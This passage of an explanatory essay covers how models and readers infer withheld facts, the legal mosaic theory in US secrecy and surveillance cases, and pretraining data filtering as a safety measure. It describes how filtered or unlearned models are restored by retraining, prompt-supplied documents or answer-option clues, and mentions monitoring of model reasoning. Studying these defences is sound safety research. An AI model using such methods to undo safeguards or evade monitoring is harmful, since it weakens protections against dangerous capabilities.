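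Ordinary training can teach a model some of what its developer withholds. Marosi and Antal (2026) found in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that a chess model that had never trained on how to respond to check learned much of the skill from other positions. But the rules for moving pieces apply throughout a game, so almost every other position was relevant practice. An isolated fact, such as the firing temperature of a particular clay, may have no such connection to the rest of the training data.

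Omitting an obscure fact is probably safer than omitting a famous one, as with masked names. If the clues point to something that a model has rarely read about, it may infer something close but better known, as GPT-3.5 did with Istanbul. But an approximate answer may be good enough, as with the sugar in the cake recipe.

Poor results on these tests are weak reassurance, however, because the models could not write out their reasoning or look at the documents again. Someone who wants to recover a missing fact can put the relevant documents in a model's prompt and let it reason about them at length. Out-of-context reasoning matters more to a developer who has removed a fact and assumes the model no longer knows it. The developer would find no statement of the fact in the training data, and might find no sign of it in the model's written reasoning either.

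### When the answer is nowhere in the training data

The fine-tuning data omitted only the link between the code and the city, and GPT-3.5's pre-training data already contained a great deal about Paris. Many redacted names are covered just as well in a model's training data, but a removed finding or step may not appear there at all.

In a further test of the function task, GPT-3.5 correctly defined functions such as x + 883. It had probably encountered very little text about that particular function, but it could already do addition and write any number. An omitted fact may likewise be a new combination of familiar parts, and those parts can sometimes be enough for a model to infer it.

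People have found new facts this way too. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson connected medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous with others reporting that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, often have unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone had linked the two findings before. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, but this was only a hypothesis until a clinical trial showed that it did help some patients. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) cites his work as the origin of the idea that recombining published evidence can anticipate later findings.

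A model that remembers a discovery can easily seem able to make it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an open model with 20 billion weights had to decide which of two rival accounts reinterpreted existing evidence. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, and the researchers made up the other two. One historical case compared Einstein's account of moving bodies with Lorentz's earlier one, which relied on an invisible medium called the aether.

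| Case | Real names | Names disguised | Names disguised, statistics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or the aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so replacing the names removed most of the model's success. It still recognised relativity, which the researchers attribute to a distinctive formula that the renaming left intact. Memory cannot fully explain why the names mattered, because the model also did much better on the invented cases when they had meaningful names. It may have used the names to work out what the quantities were and how they should behave. The test also covered only five cases and one small model, which is too little to show how well current models reason about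 unfamiliar material.

Current models can help people reach results that no document contains, as the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 show. But models used for research can reason at length and test their ideas, so such results don't establish whether a model can absorb an unstated and entirely new fact during training. That is hard to test because researchers first have to make sure that the fact is absent from the training documents.

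One approach is to train a model only on old texts and ask it about later discoveries. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. Its developers suggest in *Introducing talkie* that such models could show whether AI can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

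Some text from after Talkie's cut-off date got into its training data. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that Talkie can identify Franklin D. Roosevelt as president from 1933 to 1937, so a correct answer about a later invention could come from leaked text rather than inference. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks, using questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can recall events from after its cut-off date, later text probably leaked into its training data. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date is no substitute for training only on older text, because later knowledge still affects its answers.

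Removing a fact from a modern training set can mean removing a lot of text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested whether a model could carry facts over from English to Persian, which required keeping those facts out of its Persian training data. Lighter removal might have left clues behind, so the study used a method that removed 8.5 per cent of the Persian tokens. The model then recalled fewer of the facts. Removing a similar amount of text at random did not have the same effect, so the drop came from losing the evidence rather than from having less Persian to learn from.

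*Reconstruction* (2026) proposes a test that is closer to filling in a redacted paper. A model receives only a list of the works a paper cites, without identifying details or anything published later, and has to work out the paper's main idea. Another model compares its answer with the real title and abstract. Some earlier tests also gave the model background material prepared from the paper itself, which could reveal part of the answer. Even a bare citation list helps considerably, because the paper's authors chose each work for its relevance to their idea. A model training on a censored collection has no such list to identify the relevant documents.

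## The argument that harmless pieces add up, in court and in secrecy law

American judges were ruling on how readers combine scattered clues decades before language models could do it. According to the mosaic theory, individually harmless items can reveal something sensitive when combined. Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that this is uncontroversial as a fact about the world. It becomes controversial when officials use it to justify withholding records, silencing people or collecting information about them.

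Suppose a town has hidden a speed camera on one of eight roads, and three drivers who always speed each use four of them. Ann uses roads 1, 2, 3 and 4, Ben uses 1, 2, 5 and 6, and Cara uses 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the town has fined Ann, the camera must be on one of her four roads. If it has not fined Ben, the camera is on road 3 or 4, and if it has fined Cara, the camera is on road 3. Each answer halves the list, and a "no" helps as much as a "yes". The town could fairly argue that it should never say which drivers it has fined, even though no single answer reveals the camera's road. But combining the answers also requires knowing the drivers' routes, that there is only one camera, and that it catches everyone who speeds past it.

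### Intercepted messages and unnamed researchers

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on much the same reasoning. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of the NSA and other agencies, alleging that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants. To win, they had to show that the NSA had acquired their messages. The Secretary of Defense refused to confirm or deny this and invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security.

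The trial judge accepted the privilege for one NSA operation but rejected it for another, in which telegraph companies had handed over telegrams entering or leaving the country. Congressional investigators had already revealed so much about the second operation that he saw no danger in confirming or denying whether the NSA had acquired the plaintiffs' messages. The appeals court accepted the privilege for both. It reasoned that a foreign organisation in touch with several of the plaintiffs could work out which circuits the NSA was monitoring by comparing whose messages had been acquired and whose had not. The court wrote that intelligence gathering had become "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work.

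The plaintiffs also asked the court to draw an inference, that the NSA had acquired the messages of anyone on its lists. The agency had searched for the names of about 1,200 Americans and sent other agencies about 2,000 reports. The judges refused, because some of the reports might have come from messages that only mentioned a listed person. They were stricter with this inference than with the government's, since the government had to show only a "reasonable danger" of exposing secrets. Some difference is defensible, because the plaintiffs wanted to hold officials liable and the government wanted to avoid a risk. But as a result, no court could decide whether the interceptions had been legal. Judge David Bazelon, who voted for the full court to rehear the case, objected that his colleagues had disregarded what was already public. In another lawsuit, the government had admitted that the NSA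 acquired six of one man's messages.

In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a closer parallel to masked names. Between 1953 and 1966, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had paid for research on controlling human behaviour at 80 or more institutions, under the code name MKULTRA. A lawyer and a doctor requested the names of the institutions and researchers under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The CIA released the grant proposals and contracts, and the names of 59 institutions that had agreed to be named. It withheld the names of 21 other institutions and all 185 researchers.

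The justices allowed this, ruling that the law protected the researchers as intelligence sources and that someone familiar with the project could often deduce a researcher's name from the institution's. That is plausible, because the 185 researchers worked at about 80 institutions, an average of only two or three at each, and the released proposals described the work. Ko and colleagues' agent identified scientists in much the same way.

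Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the lower court had protected too little information, but he thought the majority's ruling protected far too much. That ruling let the CIA withhold anything that might help an observer discover the agency's sources. Marshall called this class of records "boundless" because even road maps and telephone books seemed to fall within it.

### The September 11 detainees

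After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government detained more than 700 people on immigration charges, 134 on federal criminal charges, and an undisclosed number of possible witnesses. Civil liberties groups asked for the detainees' names, their lawyers' names, and the dates and places of arrest, detention and release. They wanted to check press reports of mistreatment. The government named the people facing criminal charges but withheld the other names and most of the details, citing a FOIA exemption for law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement.

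The trial judge ordered the release of the names, ruling that this exemption required an assessment of each disclosure and could not support a blanket mosaic argument. The D.C. Circuit reversed that order by two votes to one in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003). The majority reasoned that a complete list would give terrorist groups a "composite picture" of the investigation. A group would know roughly where its members had been in September 2001, so it could use the list to see where investigators had looked and whom they had missed. The majority also let the government withhold the lawyers' names, because reporters could contact the lawyers and rebuild the list of clients.

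The civil liberties groups replied that terrorists probably already knew which of their members were in custody. "We have no way of assessing that likelihood," Judge David Sentelle wrote for the majority. He added that an official list would still confirm what a group suspected, and might expose people outside the group who had information about it. Some detainees had been held so briefly that their associates might never have noticed.

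In dissent, Judge David Tatel accused the majority of "uncritical deference" and of filling gaps in the government's case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that judges had previously applied this exemption to unclassified records without citing any deference to the agency. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, as the committee reported in *Detainee names stay secret to protect 'national security'* (2004).

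The majority described an inference that a terrorist group could draw from the list. But it had no evidence of how much the group would learn beyond what it already knew, which determines whether a release is harmful or redundant.

### Operation Mosaic

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) once tested whether its own releases could be combined to reveal sensitive information. The historian Ryan Shapiro sued for the records of this test, which the FBI called Operation Mosaic. His complaint in *Shapiro v. DOJ* (Shapiro, 2016) quotes a 1982 account by William Webster, then the FBI's director. Webster wrote that staff had reviewed material already released under the Freedom of Information Act, which they had thought safe. They found that someone could combine it with later releases, or with personal knowledge, to get clues to the identity of FBI sources or the extent of an investigation.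 He added that FBI staff had no way of knowing what each requester already knew.

That is the only published result. Webster did not say how many records his staff reviewed, how many sources they could identify or whether anyone checked the identifications. A requester on the site MuckRock wrote in *Operation Mosaic* that no details of the test had ever come out. Shapiro alleges that the test was partly a public relations effort to win limits on FOIA. Even without that motive, staff who already knew who the informants were would spot clues more easily than an outsider would. A sound test would have used reviewers who did not know the answers, and would have counted their wrong guesses too.

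The FBI told Shapiro that it had found no matching records, although an internal search slip listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive. In December 2019, in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court because the FBI had not properly explained why some files were irrelevant or how it knew that others no longer existed. The court ruled on the search and did not consider whether the mosaic theory was sound.

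### A magazine article made from public facts

The records in these cases belonged to the government, but in 1979 it tried to stop a private writer, Howard Morland, from publishing his own conclusions about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The magazine argued that he had used only information any diligent person could find. The government replied that some of the information in the article had never been published, and that even public facts could become secret when "drawn together, synthesized and collated" in a dangerous way.

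In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts of Morland's article. He gave two reasons. First, he found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, so publishing them would be an ordinary disclosure. Second, he gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which facts were relevant, asking the right questions and making good guesses. The second reason is the mosaic argument, because it treats the selection and arrangement of public facts as something new.

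Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a weapon takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. But he worried that the article could save a medium-sized country time by steering it past dead ends. He wrote that the experts on the two sides held "diametrically opposite opinions". He considered appointing a panel of independent experts but decided that it would only add more opinions.

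No higher court decided the question. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979. The ruling is therefore weak authority for restraining people who assemble public facts.

The government has firmer rules for its own documents. The executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009 let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed an association or relationship that met the usual standard for classification and that the separate items did not already reveal. A bird charity following a similar rule might publish its wardens' working days, the car parks they use and the species they monitor, but withhold a table that combines all three, because the table would lead egg collectors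 to a nest. The rule is useful because it makes someone say what the combination reveals, but it cannot stop a reader from making the same table from the published lists.

### The argument turned against the government

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit applied the mosaic argument, which the government had used to protect state secrets, to a person's movements. Police had tracked a suspect's car by satellite for nearly a month. The judges reasoned that anyone might see a single trip on a public road, but nobody would see all of them, and the whole pattern could reveal someone's religion, health or affairs. They quoted the government's own argument from *Sims*, as emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* notes.

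The Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that the tracking was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* points out that Justices Alito and Sotomayor, in separate opinions, supported some version of the mosaic approach. A trial judge then used that approach to rule against the NSA's collection of telephone records, but an appeals court overturned his order on other grounds.

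In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's mobile phone location records. Investigators had collected 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's records, which averaged 101 locations a day. In 2021, a federal appeals court extended the reasoning to a Baltimore programme that photographed most of the city from the air. Each person was only a dot in the photographs, but the court found that police could identify people by combining the photographs with other records.

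The legal scholar Orin Kerr has asked how a court can tell when enough pieces have become a mosaic. The justices in *Carpenter* said that seven days of records was enough and left shorter periods open, which is a workable but somewhat arbitrary line. Judges in these cases have the advantage of knowing who the reader is, which records the police held, and what the police concluded from them. In Carpenter's case, prosecutors used the records to place his phone near four robberies. An agency that wants to withhold a document from the public doesn't know who would read it and has to predict what they would conclude.

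### Why the argument is hard to refute

Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, accepts that the theory is essentially valid but argues that agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable ways. An agency can always suggest that an adversary might hold another piece of information that would make a record dangerous, and the person requesting the record can't see either the record or what the adversary holds. Since almost any record could combine with something, the argument has no natural limit. Jaffer, quoted in Just Security, describes the result as "a concentration of information in government hands".

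Requesters seldom win the release of a record by pointing out that similar information is already public. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* explains that a requester must identify specific public information that appears to duplicate what the agency is withholding. For classified records, the earlier disclosure must also be official, match the withheld information and be as specific. One court let the CIA withhold 180,000 pages about Guatemala even though much about its role in the 1954 coup there was public. An agency can therefore argue that a record is more dangerous because it could be combined with public facts, but a requester can rarely use the same facts to show that the record would add nothing.

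There is a reasonable case for this imbalance. An adversary can learn from official confirmation which of several rumours to believe, much as the hail records in the travel-letter example turned a guess into an answer. Judges also cannot see what a foreign intelligence service has in its files. The justices in *Sims* added that even explaining why a record is sensitive could help an adversary, so an agency may be unable to defend a sound claim in public.

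But uncertainty about the adversary weakens both sides' arguments. A judge who can't tell whether terrorists already know a name also can't tell whether they hold the other pieces needed to make it useful. In 1974 Congress amended FOIA, over President Ford's veto, to have judges decide for themselves whether classified records qualify for secrecy and to let them examine the records in private. Bazelon and Tatel both thought their colleagues had given up too much of that role. Pozen likewise wants judges to examine mosaic claims more closely.

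Courts have sometimes done so. In 1982 a trial judge let the Navy withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs supplied to the doctor's office in Congress, although the figures named no patients. According to the Department of Justice, he reasoned that someone who knew what the drugs were for could work out intimate details of patients' care. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument the following year because a mere possibility of identifying a patient was not enough. The Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2016) summarises another of Shapiro's lawsuits, in which Judge Randolph Moss refused to let the FBI withhold every search slip from its investigations. Lawfare reported that Moss later allowed the FBI to withhold slips case by case, where a skilled requester could combine them to reveal protected information.

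### What a testable claim has to state

The speed camera example illustrates what an agency would need to establish. Suppose the town is deciding whether to reveal that Cara has been fined. How much that fact helps a reader depends on what the reader already knows.

| What the reader already knows | Chance of naming the road without Cara's answer | With Cara's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The drivers' routes only | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 |
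| The routes and Ann's answer | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| The routes and both other answers | 1 in 2 | Certain |
| Both other answers but no routes | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| Where the camera is | Certain | Certain |

Let K be what the reader knows, x the disputed record and c the true conclusion. The record's contribution, in bits, is

log2(P(c given K and x) / P(c given K))

Cara's answer contributes one bit in each of the first three rows and nothing in the last two. It is most harmful when it is the only piece a reader still lacks. It doesn't help a reader who knows too little to use it or who already knows enough without it.

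Anyone making a testable mosaic claim therefore has to name the pieces the reader would combine and state a conclusion definite enough to be right or wrong. "The focus of the investigation" is too vague, but "investigators have not looked in this city" could be checked. The person making the claim also has to describe the reader, including any special knowledge, skill or time the inference takes. Finally, they have to say what the record would supply that this reader lacks and could not easily get elsewhere.

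| Dispute | Pieces | Conclusion | Reader | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-war plaintiffs | Whose messages the NSA had acquired | Which circuits it monitored | A foreign group in touch with several plaintiffs | The NSA's confirmation or denial |
| CIA researchers | Released proposals and an institution's name | A researcher's name | A foreign intelligence service | The institution's name |
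| September 11 detainees | All the names, and the group's own knowledge | Where investigators had looked | A terrorist group | A complete official list |
| *The Progressive* | Public facts and some new ideas | How the weapon worked | A medium-sized country | Morland's selection and the new ideas |

The CIA's claim about its researchers comes closest to meeting the standard, because its conclusion is a name that is either right or wrong. The agency could have given the released proposals to two groups of cleared outside specialists and told only one group which institutions were involved. If that group had correctly named many more researchers than the other, the result would have solidly supported the claim. A judge could have examined the results in private. Warren's worry about collecting more opinions would not have applied, because the specialists would have attempted the inference themselves.

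Such a test wouldn't show what an adversary secretly knows, but an agency could repeat it with several assumed levels of knowledge, as Charpentier and Lison did when they gave their system four levels of background material. If the record made a difference only to readers who already had nearly everything else, the agency would have to explain why it thought an adversary had that much. The case would still require judgement, but the judge would know which assumption it depended on.

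### Information hazards and cheap collation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general account of harmful knowledge in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint, while a general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details. The H5N1 dispute involved both. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which known facts matter, because this saves a person looking for a way to do harm from searching through many useless possibilities.

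Morland's article was an attention hazard to the extent that his facts were public. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire by suggesting that it is valuable. Readers learned from the government's lawsuit that an obscure magazine had something worth finding, and others published the information within months. Classifying a compilation carries a similar risk if outsiders learn which unclassified lists officials want to keep apart.

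AI makes it cheaper to search for revealing combinations. Suppose a disputed record might be revealing when combined with two of 100 public records. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 825 hours, or more than 20 working weeks. At one cent per combination, using a model would cost about $50. These figures are invented, but Lermen and colleagues' searches for people's real names were also cheap.

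A model that can easily combine pieces can also easily produce false leads. If one combination reveals something true and 1 per cent of the others suggest something false but plausible, the model will return about 49 false leads along with the true one. As with the masked city, how much the false leads matter depends on how long each one takes to check.

Judges in the earlier rulings often assumed that the dangerous reader was a trained analyst in a foreign intelligence service. A capable model gives many more people some of that analyst's background knowledge and patience, which strengthens the case for withholding a record that really would reveal a secret when combined with other information. But it also weakens the case for restraining someone like Morland. Warren gave weight to the skill needed to find and select public facts, but if any reader with a model can make the same selection,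 publishing it adds less to what an adversary could do alone.

Surveillance law faces the same change. In *Jones*, Justice Alito observed that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because following someone for weeks took so many people. A model that can easily link location records, purchases and photographs removes another practical protection. If courts accept that the government can withhold records because strangers might piece them together, it is hard to see why they should ignore the police piecing together records of a person's life.

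Models could also make mosaic claims easier to test. An agency could ask a model for the sensitive conclusion, first with only the public records and then with the disputed record added. The agency would have to run the model on secure computers and check that it had not already learned the answer in training. The experiments with City 50337 showed that a model can learn a fact in training even if no document states it. If the model reached the conclusion without the disputed record, withholding that record would achieve little. If it succeeded only with the record, the agency would have better evidence than the judges had in 2003.

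A failure would be harder to interpret, because a stronger model might succeed a year later and nobody can withdraw a record once it is public. Agencies could reasonably ask judges to allow for some improvement in models. But if they could cite any future model, however capable, their argument would again be one that no test could refute.

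## Removing a dangerous subject before training

Developers choose a language model's training data, so they can try to remove a whole subject from it instead of cutting a few details from a text. If they succeed, the model will lack the background information it would need to fill in a redacted passage. An agency that withholds one record has less control, because it can't stop people from combining the records they already have.

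Many developers already filter their training data to some extent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a language model whose developers removed personal data and adult content before training but left filters for individual harms until later. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent relative to random guessing, while it kept its useful abilities. This appears to mean that the model lost a third of its margin over guessing. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25 per cent, accuracy might drop from 55 to 45 per cent.

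Most researchers use a proxy domain instead, because the models they can afford to train from scratch are too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

### Cutting documents and cutting words

A document filter scores each document and discards those above a threshold. This works poorly when a subject is spread thinly across many documents. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23 per cent of the documents in a collection of educational web pages contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18 per cent of the collection, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so the filter would have discarded an equal amount of harmless text and left medical remarks in the other documents.

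Filtering individual tokens avoids this but requires a label for every word, and the right label depends on context. The word "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In an existing language model, Rathi and Radford found 600 features that responded to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let them catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just its last word. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the labels and ran it over the full collection.

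The classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. When Rathi and Radford added more errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove anything remotely medical restored some of its effectiveness, but the models then needed more training to recover their other abilities.

Whether a token filter hides a medical word or leaves it visible affects what the model learns from the rest of the sentence. If the filter hides "ibuprofen" in "After the match she took an ibuprofen and went back to work", the model learns only that someone took something. If the word stays visible, the model still reads it while learning to predict "and went back to work". From thousands of such sentences, it may gradually learn that people take ibuprofen and then feel well enough to carry on. The advantage of leaving the word visible is that the rest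 of the sentence still makes sense.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text, then measured their loss on medical papers. To express the difference, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one did:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

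When the filter hid medical words, the largest models needed more than 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same medical ability as they would have without the filter. This slowdown was about 30 times when the filter removed documents instead.

The researchers trained larger models on proportionally more text, so the computation grew with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in model size. The 1.8-billion-weight model trained with hidden words predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights. A model of the same size trained with document filtering did about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

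A large slowdown can correspond to a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If each doubling of computation lowered the loss by 3 per cent, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 48 per cent higher, and a 30-fold slowdown about 16 per cent higher. The slowdown also compares models before anyone tries to restore the missing knowledge, so a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computation to restore it.

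Under both kinds of filtering, the models also scored near chance on medical questions from Indian entrance exams and the US licensing exam. Their scores in other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. When another model graded answers to everyday health questions, it rated those from the token-filtered models 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with hidden words described a cold as "a lack of heat", usually below 10°C.

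Rathi and Radford had to train on educational pages because even their largest unfiltered models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. But the slowdown from filtering grew with model size, so results from the small models may understate the effect. Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective.

### The cost of leaving words visible

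Anyone who can download a model's weights can try to teach it the missing subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they included a model that had trained on everything and then gone through RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to an unwanted subject.

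For a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the document filter required retraining on 1.5 times as much medical text as undoing RMU. Undoing the token filter required 3 times as much as RMU if the filter had left the words visible, but 13 times as much if it had hidden them.

The difference suggests that the models learned something about medical words just from seeing them in context, much as a model can infer an unstated fact from scattered clues. Developers who train on redacted traces should therefore replace the sensitive words rather than only exclude them from the loss.

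### Filtering a larger model

*Deep Ignorance* tested document filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on their biological-threat proxy. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and removed only 4.96 per cent there. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the proxy topics and no noticeable loss of general ability.

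The researchers then retrained the models on the proxy documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, which in earlier studies had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it was enough to undo circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal state when it processes harmful text.

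But 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be the main obstacle, since the team that created the proxy test and its documents had spent more than $200,000. A filter would therefore offer the most protection against someone who cannot get documents on the subject. Enough redacted papers could weaken that protection, because they might teach a filtered model the general subject even without the removed details.

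Slow relearning doesn't prove that missing information is the cause. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that the arrangement of a model's weights can change how quickly it relearns, even when its behaviour and training data stay the same.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* studied a subject closer to a real hazard, viral proteins, in models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Removing these proteins from the training data made all but the smallest of the models worse at predicting them, without harming their predictions of other proteins. Both the effect and the effort needed to reverse it grew with model size.

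*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), however, cites a study that found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. It also leaves open whether larger models need more thorough filters. Larger models learn more from each example, so a very capable one might learn a dangerous subject from a few passages that the filter missed.

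### High scores without knowledge

It is hard to test whether a model lacks knowledge with multiple-choice questions, because the wording of the options can give away the answer. On the four-option proxy test in *Deep Ignorance*, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing. Question writers often add qualifications to make the right answer precise, while the wrong ones can be short. For example, someone who has never baked could probably guess why bakers cut the top of a loaf if the options were "for luck", "to cool it", "to save flour" and "to control where the crust splits as the dough expands".

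The effect on the results can be large. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g, it scores

score = k + (1 − k) × g

The researchers trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50 per cent on the public version of the test. If the model guessed at random when it didn't know an answer, that score would mean it knew a third of the answers. If its guesses were as accurate as always choosing the longest answer, it would have known only about 7 per cent.

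The researchers therefore made two stricter tests. In the first, they discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, the model saw and rated each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance on the second test. An attack that altered the models' internal state raised their scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the second test, which suggests that it mostly improved their guessing.

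The researchers wrote false versions of the proxy documents and trained models on them, hoping that wrong beliefs would make the true facts harder to learn. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores. Clues in the wording of the options may also explain this result. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to use these clues without learning the true facts.

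A test of reassembly could go wrong in the same way. If researchers offer a model four candidates for a redacted word, it may choose correctly because only one fits the grammar or the length of the gap. Researchers could avoid some of these clues by asking the model to write the missing word. They could also give the same candidates to a model that has not seen the passage and subtract its success rate from the first model's.

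### Supplying the missing passage

Filtering training data limits what a model learns in training, but users can still supply the missing material in a prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but easy with it. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one, so the filtered models could use information about a subject they had not learned in training.

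Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so combining it with filtering gave broader protection. But none of the defences held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

These passages contained the answers, so the test measured reading rather than reassembly. A redacted passage is harder to use, because the answer is missing and a filtered model may not know it either. Filtering and redaction could therefore reinforce each other. For example, a model that had never read about pottery might understand a guide with the firing temperature blacked out but not know what the temperature should be. With a search tool, however, it could find another guide and copy the number.

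The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add little. The model might still help someone who could find the right page but not understand it. Rathi and Radford add that a capable model could learn a filtered subject from a few examples in its prompt. They expect the model would have to write out a lot of reasoning to use those examples, which would give monitoring software more chances to notice.

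A filtered model's ability to use supplied passages can be an advantage for a company that runs its own models. The company could offer the same filtered model to all users but let only approved researchers connect it to a database on the sensitive subject.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filters inevitably miss some text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the damage by reserving a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and deleting that part after training. In their main experiment, they reserved about 1.5 to 3 per cent of the components in each layer.

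The researchers used text labelled as the unwanted subject to adjust only the reserved weights. They switched those weights off for some of the text labelled as safe, so that the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model as usual on the remaining text. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They first trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights had begun to handle Spanish, training on unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusted those weights too. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned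 from all of it.

Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because most of its words are different. Biology overlaps far more with neighbouring subjects, so Shilov and colleagues' second experiment, which used Wikipedia, was a harder test. They trained a model with 254 million weights and removed its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7 per cent of the text. Their method removed more of this knowledge than filtering did for the same level of general performance, although training took about 5 per cent more computation to reach that level.

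Undoing the method took 350 retraining steps, the same as undoing a strict filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology. A filter that removed only articles classified as biology took 325 steps to undo, and RMU took 50. Confining the subject therefore kept more neighbouring knowledge than the strict filter without making the model easier to retrain. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the amount in the original training data, so the attacker had to repeat much of the original training.

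A developer can also keep a copy of the model with the reserved weights intact for trusted users, without another training run. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a similar approach to unwanted behaviour learned through reinforcement learning in models with up to eight billion weights.

### Suppressing a subject during pre-training

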